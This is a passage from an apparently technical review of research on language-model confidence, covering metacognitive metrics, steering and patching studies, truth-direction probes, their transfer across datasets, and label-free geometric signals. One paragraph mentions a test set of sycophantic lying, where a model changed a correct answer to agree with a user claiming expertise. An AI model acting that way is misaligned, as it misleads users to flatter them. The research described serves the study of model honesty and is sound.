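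If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the M-ratio is 0.6, and the confidence ratings have lost some of the information that was available for the task. A ratio of 1 means they have lost none.

Dai and Wang report M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. The standard method calculates d′ from the person's responses to the task, but Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. Their ratio therefore compares the ratings with themselves at different cut-offs. It doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge its ratings reflect, so their AUROCs and the counts of favourite numbers are safer evidence.

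Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used the M-ratio in an early version and later dropped it. Open questions have no left-or-right choice from which to calculate d′, and using correctness in its place pushes the ratio towards 1 for any model. The version of July 2026 uses a different measure:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The measure divides the mutual information between the confidence score and correctness by the entropy of correctness. The entropy is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and it equals one bit when half the answers are right. The mutual information is how much knowing the score reduces that uncertainty, so a result of 0.30 means the score removes 30% of it.

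The study covers four open-weight models, 8,000 factual questions and seven levels of sampling randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. It measures confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which is an output-based measure but not stated confidence. On trivia questions, this confidence was more informative for the base version of Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.300 for information and got 47.8% of its answers right, than for the more accurate Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.151 and got 62.7% right. This pattern is tentative because it rests on four models, and on a second question set the ranking by accuracy was unrelated to the ranking by information.

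An earlier version reported a perfect inverse relation between the two rankings, but much of it came from marking errors. The automatic marker missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it did not detect correct answers inside longer sentences. After the correction, Mistral-7B fell from the most informative of the four models to third.

Three of these models also appear in the saturation study. Their token probabilities separated right from wrong trivia answers with AUROCs of 0.760 to 0.833, while no model's stated confidence in that study had an AUROC above 0.683. The gap is only approximate because the question samples and sampling settings differed, but it suggests that the ratings were weak more because of how the models turned information into a number than because the models lacked information.

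### How a model produces its rating

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two explanations of where a model's confidence rating comes from. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might form an estimate around the time it answers, store it and retrieve it later.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question and the model's own answer, followed by a newline, the rating instructions, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A token's hidden states can draw only on text up to that token, so the hidden states at the newline contain no information about the rating request, and any confidence estimate there must have formed without it.

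They began with steering, which means adding a vector to hidden states to see whether it changes behaviour. They found directions that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence trials and added them at different places in the prompt. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline or at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state determines the answer's first word.

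Next, they used activation patching to replace the representations of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials. The model could no longer judge what it had written, and its rating dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline, in a single layer, recovered part of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the state at the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers, and that result is less informative because the model computes its rating directly from that state. Replacing the newline's state with an average while leaving the answer intact partly disrupted the rating.

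To test whether the newline stored only the content of the answer, with confidence following from that content, Kumaran and colleagues moved hidden states between trials. A newline state from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating in a high-confidence trial, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised the rating in a low-confidence trial. Swaps between trials of equal confidence disturbed the ratings less and did not shift them in the same way. This is the best evidence that the newline holds information about confidence in particular.

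Finally, they blocked attention, which lets a token draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens. Preventing the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. This is evidence against the idea that the model works out its confidence from scratch when asked. Blocking the colon from the newline also had no effect at first, possibly because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers is consistent with information passing from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

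But each block left most ratings unchanged, so this is probably not the only route, and Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant one. They found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and on mathematics and general knowledge questions. The pattern also held for the most part in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Disrupting the newline alone did little in Magistral, apparently because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

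They also tested whether the stored estimate just summarized token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained 38%. The rating therefore contains information that the token probabilities do not, though this does not necessarily make it more accurate. In the same experiments, the stated ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

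### Ratings as a sign of commitment

Stated confidence may well also track how ready the model is to give its answer rather than withhold it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models tested, it helped predict which answers the model would later withhold, even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities.

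Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with eight models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of any later decision. In a second stage it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". The same rating could then serve as a predictor of two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model would keep it. Kumaran subtracted one AUROC from the other:

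gap = AUROC for keeping the answer − AUROC for correctness

A rating that mainly tracked correctness should have a gap near zero. In four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the gap for ratings in words ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 across two question sets. For calibrated token probabilities, the median gap was about 0.02. Four reasoning models were tested on four question sets, and the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-and-question-set combinations. Across all models and conditions, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16.

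Kumaran considers a simple alternative explanation. A model might have one graded estimate of whether it is right and withhold every answer for which that estimate falls below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision very well and correctness less well, even if it contained only an estimate of correctness.

To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64 in the four non-reasoning models. It had almost no relation to correctness, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and separate from the evidence for the answer.

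The result doesn't show what that component is. It could be a tendency to commit that is unrelated to truth. It could also come from a mistaken belief that the answer is right, which would both raise the model's rating and lead it to keep the answer. The remainder would look the same in both cases. In the second case, the rating would be faithful even in Oliveira's strict sense, because it would report the model's own estimate. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still be a form of confidence.

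The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B fit the behavioural results. Just after the answer, before any mention of the second stage, a probe predicted whether the model would keep the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared along with the answer. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, much as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found for accuracy and stated confidence.

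Kumaran then steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that did not overlap with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. This shows that the direction can influence whether a model answers, but only in one model. In Gemma 3 27B, the stated-confidence and token-probability directions overlapped too much for the same test.

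### Ratings that rise with accuracy

Even so, stated confidence is sometimes a good guide to correctness. In a pilot study of medical diagnosis, researchers wrote 45 fictional case descriptions and asked gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, whether each showed Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. They used three versions of the prompt for each case, giving 135 trials. On the trials that required a choice, the model was right 93.5% of the time, its average confidence was 78.4%, and its confidence ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.876.

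The ratings also rose as the evidence in a case pointed more clearly to one diagnosis, and fell when the researchers left information out. They were higher for right answers than for wrong ones even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of the evidence, so the model was not responding to that alone. But this comparison relies on few errors. An accuracy of 93.5% in at most 135 trials means at most about nine, and some of those were probably the same case in a different prompt. The errors were concentrated in Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, where the model was overconfident.

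Cao and colleagues found a similar relation in nine models. The models were more accurate on problems they rated higher, whether they gave the rating before or after solving them. But they did not use this information to manage their effort. Their reasoning was not consistently longer or shorter on problems they had rated as doubtful.

Cao and colleagues therefore built a program around the model to act on its ratings. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on 100 separate problems to decide from the two ratings whether an answer was trustworthy. If the answer was not trustworthy, the program prompted the model to try again, giving it the earlier answer, that answer's rating and the model's stated reason for doubt. When there were several attempts, a final step chose among them.

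With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 difficult problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. Some of the gain came from the extra attempts, which raised the average cost per problem from $0.29 to $0.78. But making four attempts at every problem and combining them cost an average of $1.42 and reached only 53.7%, so making extra attempts selectively did help. The program, not the model, controlled the selection, using a rule learned from labelled answers.

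The ratings varied usefully from problem to problem, but several attempts at the same problem tended to get similar ratings, which did not reliably identify the best attempt. Cao and colleagues therefore hid the ratings from the final step. Ratings like these can help a user decide which questions to check, but they are much less useful for choosing between answers to the same question, such as "BMW" and "Volvo Buses".

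### Why the results differ

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models, covering 33 tested in March and April 2026. Each model answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.806. Opus 4.7 scored 0.792, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765, and GPT-5.4 0.649. Gemma 3 1B was at chance, with 0.498.

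| Study | Models | Questions | Form of rating | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli, saturation study | seven, with 3 to 9 billion parameters | trivia, open answers | 0–100, with the answer | 0.53–0.68 |
| Dai and Wang | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models | knowledge, mathematics, misconceptions | 0–100, with the answer | 0.74–0.88 |
| Cacioli, atlas | 33, from Gemma 3 1B to Opus 4.7 | MMLU, multiple choice | 0–100, with the answer | 0.50–0.81 |
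| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | trivia, open answers | phrases, after the answer | 0.71 |
| Kumaran | four non-reasoning models | hard multiple choice | phrases or 0–100, after the answer | 0.51–0.68 |

Larger and newer models generally do better, but size alone doesn't explain the results in the table. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 when it used a phrase to state its confidence in trivia answers, but 0.565 when it used a number for multiple-choice questions. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the questions or the way of asking. The switch from phrases to numbers probably explains little of it, because Kumaran and colleagues still measured an AUROC of 0.68 when they asked Gemma 3 27B for a number from 0 to 9. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also did much better in the atlas than GPT-5.4, with AUROCs of about 0.80.

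Confidence ratings can rank answers easily when some questions are plainly harder than others. The medical study deliberately varied the strength of the evidence, which probably helped gpt-4.1-nano's score. Kumaran's questions were all difficult, and the ratings were weak. In the atlas, results also varied by subject, with an average AUROC of 0.750 for applied and professional subjects and 0.655 for formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485, about chance, on natural science.

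Newer models can also improve for different reasons. Cacioli gave newer models the questions that their predecessors had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B answered 82.6% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors correctly, but its confidence barely fell on those it still got wrong. Its higher AUROC came mainly from making fewer confident mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89.1 to 81.2. That drop is better evidence of improved self-assessment, although it rests on 80 questions.

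How researchers process the ratings can matter as much as the model. In the first version of the atlas, gpt-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530. The software had failed to find a rating in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. Without those 50s, the AUROC was 0.800.

Twenty of the models had also taken Cacioli's earlier test, which had them choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between how well a model's choices separated right answers from wrong ones on that test and how well its ratings did so on MMLU was 0.00. A good result with one kind of question and one way of asking is therefore weak evidence that the same model's confidence will be informative with another. This is consistent with Kumaran, who compared ratings and decisions about the same answers within each model.

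## Geometric signals learned from labelled answers

The probe in the Volvo example learned from answers already marked right or wrong, and researchers build most hidden-state scores this way. These scores have worked very well on the kind of question they were trained on but often fail on other kinds. Most of the best results come from answers that the researchers supplied.

### Why right and wrong answers separate

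Ordinary training teaches a language model to predict text, not to label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why its hidden states should separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this separation helps prediction, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

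They checked this in a collection of news articles whose annotators judged whether each event really happened. About 2.1% of the mentions judged with certainty were false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high but still very low.

To see how the separation could arise, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The network first memorised which attribute belonged to which subject. Later, it began to recall the subject's correct attribute and subtract the attribute in the sequence, and it did the same in reverse for the subject. If all four vectors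 have length 1, they cancel in a true sequence and combine into a vector of length 2 in a false one. A normalisation step then rescales every hidden state to the same length, which allows a flat boundary to separate true sequences from false ones.

In this toy network, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows a subject in the training text, so a popular misconception would count as true. The mechanism therefore can't fully explain why probes do well on TruthfulQA, where many of the wrong answers are popular misconceptions.

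### From two averages to a score

The simplest direction for correctness is the arrow from the average wrong answer to the average right one. If μ_c is the centroid (the mean hidden state) of the right answers and μ_i is the centroid of the wrong ones, the direction is:

θ = μ_c − μ_i

The product θ · h gives the score for a new hidden state h. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the difference of means can find a better direction than logistic regression. Suppose truth varies along one direction and topic varies along another, not at right angles to it. Logistic regression finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, so it tilts its weights to reduce interference from topic. The tilt helps on similar data, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. In the difference of means, topic averages out as long as both groups cover the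 same topics. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means directions had more influence on what the model wrote.

Cho and colleagues use the distances to the two centroids instead:

score(h) = exp(−‖h − μ_c‖) / [exp(−‖h − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖h − μ_i‖)]

In a two-dimensional example, the centroid of right answers is at (2, 0), the centroid of wrong answers is at (0, 0), and a new answer is at (1.5, 1). The new answer's distance from the right-answer centroid is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.118, and its distance from the wrong-answer centroid is √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.803. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.327 and 0.165, so the score is 0.327 / (0.327 + 0.165), or about 0.665. Any point nearer to the right-answer centroid scores above one half, so the boundary between the groups is the vertical line x = 1, halfway between the centroids.

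Multiplying every coordinate by ten increases the distances to 11.18 and 18.03 and the score to about 0.999, although the answer is no more likely to be right. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The score is therefore not a probability until a researcher calibrates it.

### From true statements to correct answers

Early researchers tried to detect whether a statement was true, not whether a model had answered correctly. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones, across several subjects, using a language model's hidden states. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), the networks could also classify statements about a subject not used in training, and later researchers found that plain logistic regression did about as well. Also in 2023, Burns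 and colleagues found a similar direction in the hidden states without using labels. But when Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's work with changes as simple as adding "not" to the statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

Marks and Tegmark studied this failure in LLaMA-2, an earlier family of open-weight models, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a plain statement linking them is true and a negated one is false.

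They also checked that true statements were not simply the more probable ones. For negated statements about cities, the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement was negatively correlated with its truth (r = −0.63). After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave France the highest probability of any country.

A similar change happens between the layers of a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements almost completely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers it handled both kinds. Arithmetic statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" became separable only in later layers, probably because the model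 has to compute the result first. Telling the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. Results from one layer and one prompt may therefore reflect that choice more than the model as a whole.

Probes can sometimes generalize across sentence structures. Those in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did better with "and".

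Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied errors in answers that models had written themselves. Their probes worked on the question sets used for training but failed on others, and most later work has tried to explain or fix that failure. Poulis and colleagues distinguish research on the truth of statements given to a model from research on the correctness of its own output. A probe that recognises false statements about cities may not help much to spot a model's own mistakes.

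### Two to eight dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho and colleagues studied how simple a correctness detector could be. They tested eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Most of the work used the paired right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA, and no question appeared in both the training and test data.

They reduced each hidden state to a few numbers with partial least squares, a method that finds the directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the labels. They then trained probes on the first one, two, three or more directions. For every model, the probe did best with two to eight directions. The table lists five of the models.

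| Model | Best number of dimensions | AUROC at that number | AUROC with 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3 | 0.758 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 0.895 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 | 0.896 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.902 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 0.951 | 0.939 |

Cho and colleagues interpret the decline as noise. With a fixed number of labels, a probe with more dimensions has more chances to learn accidental patterns. A few dimensions are enough for a good detector, but the others also contain some information about correctness. In a separate test, the researchers removed the most predictive direction, trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this 32 times. The probes still reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75 in the five models tested. Nobody has yet worked out what the individual dimensions represent.

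Within the small subspace, the two-centroid score came within 0.02 of logistic regression in all nine models compared. Using two or three centroids per group instead of one lowered the results on Qwen2-7B by 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that right answers form one cluster and wrong answers another, with similar shapes and different centres. The shift between centres also exists in the full hidden states, where the difference of means had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91. Projecting onto eight dimensions added 0.03 to 0.08. But the researchers first had to put every entry on the same scale. Without that step, GPT-2's score was 0.47, slightly below chance.

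The method needs few labels because averages can be estimated from few examples. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, which is 90% of the value with all the data. Since guessing gives 0.5, 25 labels recover about 70% of the detector's advantage over guessing. With 100 labels, the AUROC was 0.76. Qwen2-7B needed more labels to get near its higher maximum, scoring 0.780 with 25 and 0.907 with 400.

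Cho and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations of the detector's success. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, so length explains little. They then trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on new questions, with openings such as "To be precise" added to the answers. Its AUROC was still 0.926, which rules out much dependence on such phrases. A difference in content could still explain the result, for instance if the right answers in TruthfulQA tend to make more cautious claims.

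### What steering, erasure and alignment search show

To test whether the correctness direction affects the model, Cho and colleagues tried three interventions, which they stress are not interchangeable.

In their first experiment, they learned a correctness direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered the model by adding that direction to its hidden states while it answered the other 617. Qwen2-7B got 61% of answers wrong with the strongest steering towards "wrong", 56% without steering, and 52% with the strongest steering towards "right", a range of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction each changed the error rate by less than one point. This is fairly good evidence that the learned direction influences what Qwen2-7B writes, although most of its errors remained.

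In the other five models tested, the learned direction reduced errors by 2.8 to 10.0 points, but the controls did not always have so little effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the learned direction reduced errors by 2.8 points, while the control at right angles to it increased them by 4.5. The marking was also crude, since it was based on whether an answer shared more words with the correct reference answers or the incorrect ones.

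Erasure removes a direction from a model's hidden states to see what is lost. Cho and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal most damages a linear detector. Removing it reduced detection to chance in all five models tested, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51, so a linear detector depends on that direction. The researchers did not measure the effect on the models' answers, so the result does not show that the models depend on it too. It also does not show how many dimensions the models use, since removing one direction can be enough to reduce a linear detector to chance.

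Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search to estimate how many dimensions carry the causal effect. This method learns a rotation of the hidden states, swaps a chosen number of the rotated coordinates between a right and a wrong answer, and checks whether the predicted label changes. In the five models tested, it worked best with one to five coordinates, and they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect. But they ran the search on stored hidden states and checked for changes in a classifier's prediction, not in the model's written output. Changing the number of coordinates also made little difference to the scores. Mistral-7B scored 0.924 with one coordinate and 0.927 with three. The limit of five therefore describes the classifier, and the model itself may use more or fewer dimensions.

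Of the three, only steering tested the model's behaviour. It leaves open whether a direction that can change an answer also counts as the model's own knowledge.

### Where output-based measures do as well

The detector had a large advantage over output-based measures only on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues compared it with P(True) using the same model and prompt on three other question sets: SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), and FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim).

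| Question set | P(True) | Two-centroid score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

All of these AUROCs are for Qwen2-7B. P(True) did very well on the ordinary question sets, so faulty measurement does not explain its failure on TruthfulQA.

The comparison gives the centroids one advantage, because they came from labelled answers to the same kind of question, while P(True) used no labels. Someone with a few hundred marked answers from the right subject can use this advantage, but a user with questions of an unknown kind cannot. For that user, the method's usefulness depends on whether the same centroids or direction work on new kinds of question.

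### Transfer between question sets

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Across eight models, the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, and for several models it was almost exactly chance. Probes trained separately on each dataset worked well for most models, so the hidden states contained information about correctness, but along a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA.

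They then trained the probe on three question sets together and tested it on a held-out fourth set. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on other sets | Trained on three sets, tested on a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
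| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

Joint training raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the three GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size is the reason, because all the larger models had also been trained to follow instructions and none of the GPT-2 models had.

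On a fifth question set, HaluEval, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Reversing the lowest-scoring probe's ranking would raise its score from 0.18 to 0.82, so the probe did contain information about HaluEval answers, but with the sign flipped. Yet the directions learned from the two sets were almost at right angles, which would normally suggest that they were unrelated.

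Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show how an ordinary cosine can mislead in such cases. Hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others, but cosine similarity gives every direction equal weight. They instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary along each direction:

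cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the data have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the variance-weighted cosine is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. Two probes with these directions would give similar scores to most answers, because they agree on the axis that accounts for most of the variation. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A near-zero cosine between two correctness directions is therefore weak evidence that they are unrelated.

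### One general direction or many

Ying and colleagues tested whether models have a direction for truth that works across subjects. They used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, together with several tests of dishonesty. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. But they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lying, where the model had changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them. So if a probe trained on one dataset fails to transfer, that doesn't prove there is no general direction, because training on that dataset alone may not find it.

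Azizian and colleagues trained probes on answers that three models of up to 8 billion parameters had written to seven question sets, covering general knowledge, biology, reading and mathematics. The probes transferred between some of the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere. Training on six sets did not make them transfer reliably to the seventh, and a more complex detector with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did not solve the problem either.

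Part of this disagreement comes from what the researchers tested. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they evaluated it on. When Azizian and colleagues did the same, their joint probe also came close to the specialised ones. But adding together the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets. A direction that works on every dataset used in training may therefore combine separate directions that happen not to interfere with one another, and such a combination would not necessarily work on a new dataset.

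Steering results give some support to this view. Ying and colleagues added different directions to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the model preferred right answers to wrong ones on factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one dataset increased this preference slightly, while the general direction reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that only the specific directions may influence the model's output. However, the test used only factual questions, and the general direction had come partly from examples of sycophancy, so the comparison was uneven.

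It is harder to explain why Cho and colleagues achieved transfer to unseen question sets and Azizian and colleagues did not. Cho and colleagues used supplied answers to questions about knowledge and common sense, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers, included mathematics, and had another language model mark the answers. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time. According to Ying and colleagues, an earlier study by Liu, Chen and others (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave reliable transfer.

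Poor transfer makes it hard to set a reliable threshold for accepting answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to set one that would accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar question set. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

### Answers the model writes itself

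Most results in *The Confidence Manifold* come from supplied answers. Cho and colleagues ran one direct test of how much this matters, using multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, where a program can mark the chosen letter exactly. The centroid detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen itself. They also had the model write free-form answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but reported no AUROC because their two methods of marking agreed so poorly.

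A drop like this is expected even if the hidden states work the same way in both cases. Supplied wrong answers include many that the model would never have chosen, and these are probably the easiest to recognise. The model's own errors are wrong answers it chose over the alternatives, so they include few of these easy cases. The detector also learned its subspace from supplied answers, and one fitted to the model's own answers might do better. The test covered one model and 199 of its answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a detector built this way should score closer to 0.688 than to 0.957 when used in practice to catch a model's own mistakes.

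## Geometric signals that need no labels

A detector trained on labelled answers needs someone to mark those answers, and it often fails on new kinds of question. Some researchers have therefore looked for geometric signals that need no labels. These signals rely instead on an assumption about how errors relate to a model's internal states, for example that the model is wrong more often on unfamiliar questions, or that the internal representations of wrong answers are more scattered. Some of the signals apply to a question before the model answers it, some to an answer, and some to a whole model.

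### Distance from familiar questions

A model may be less reliable on questions unlike those it handles well. To estimate how unfamiliar a new question is, a researcher collects hidden states for a reference set of ordinary questions and measures how far the new question's hidden state is from their centroid.

Like ordinary cosine similarity, straight-line distance gives every direction equal weight. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by counting in standard deviations:

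D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the centroid of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix. Suppose the centroid is at (0, 0) and the reference points are uncorrelated across the two axes, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation out, so its distance is 2 / 2 = 1. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations out, so its distance is 2 / 0.5 = 4. Both are 2 units from the centroid in a straight line, but the second is far more unusual relative to the reference set.

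The formula is hard to use with few examples. If a researcher has 50 reference questions and hidden states with several thousand entries, the sample has no variation along most directions, so the formula would divide by zero. The researcher then has to reduce the number of dimensions, add a small constant to the variances, or use a simpler distance.

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, used a simpler signal, distance from answerable questions. Du tested whether this distance could reveal unanswerable questions before Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B or Mistral-7B wrote anything. The questions came in pairs that differed in one element. For example, Du paired "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" with the unanswerable "What is the last Fibonacci number?" One factual pair was about the currencies of Japan and Atlantis. The code pairs were about what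 a Python expression returns, and one expression in each pair caused an error or ran forever.

For each question, Du averaged the last-layer hidden states over all tokens and subtracted the mean of all questions in that run. The score was the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, between the result and the centroid of the answerable questions of the same kind. Du compared it with two output-based measures: a search for refusal words in the model's reply and disagreement among five sampled replies. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models.

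| Questions | Pairs | Distance from centroid | Words of refusal | Disagreement among replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.30–0.62 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.37–0.50 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.00–0.47 |

These figures probably overstate how well the distance score works, because part of the gap comes from the method. Subtracting a mean taken over both groups pushes their averages to opposite sides of the origin. Each answerable question also contributes to the centroid it is compared with, and Du does not describe leaving it out. Splitting the questions into two groups at random would therefore still produce some gap.

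Du's significance test accounts for this by reassigning the labels at random 5,000 times and recomputing the centroid each time. The gap for mathematics was far larger than chance would produce in all three models (p < 0.0001). For code, only Qwen's gap was clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.008), and for facts, no model's gap was. Du concludes that distance from the centroid gives no reliable signal for factual questions, but ten pairs are too few to rule out a modest signal.

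It is also unclear what the mathematics score detects. One pair consists of 17 multiplied by 19 and 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. The second question is unusual for arithmetic whether or not it has an answer. In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable questions were closer to the factual centroid than to the mathematical one. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, the gap was largest between layers 2 and 5. Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words of a question could often match early-layer probes. Du accepts that odd wording could explain the result and did not control for it.

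### Why answerability is not correctness

A question is answerable if it has an answer, even if the model gets it wrong, for example by writing that 17 × 19 is 313 when it is 323. A model can also reply correctly to an unanswerable question, such as by explaining that there is no last Fibonacci number. Du's score is fixed before the model writes anything, so it is the same whether the model then answers 313 or 323.

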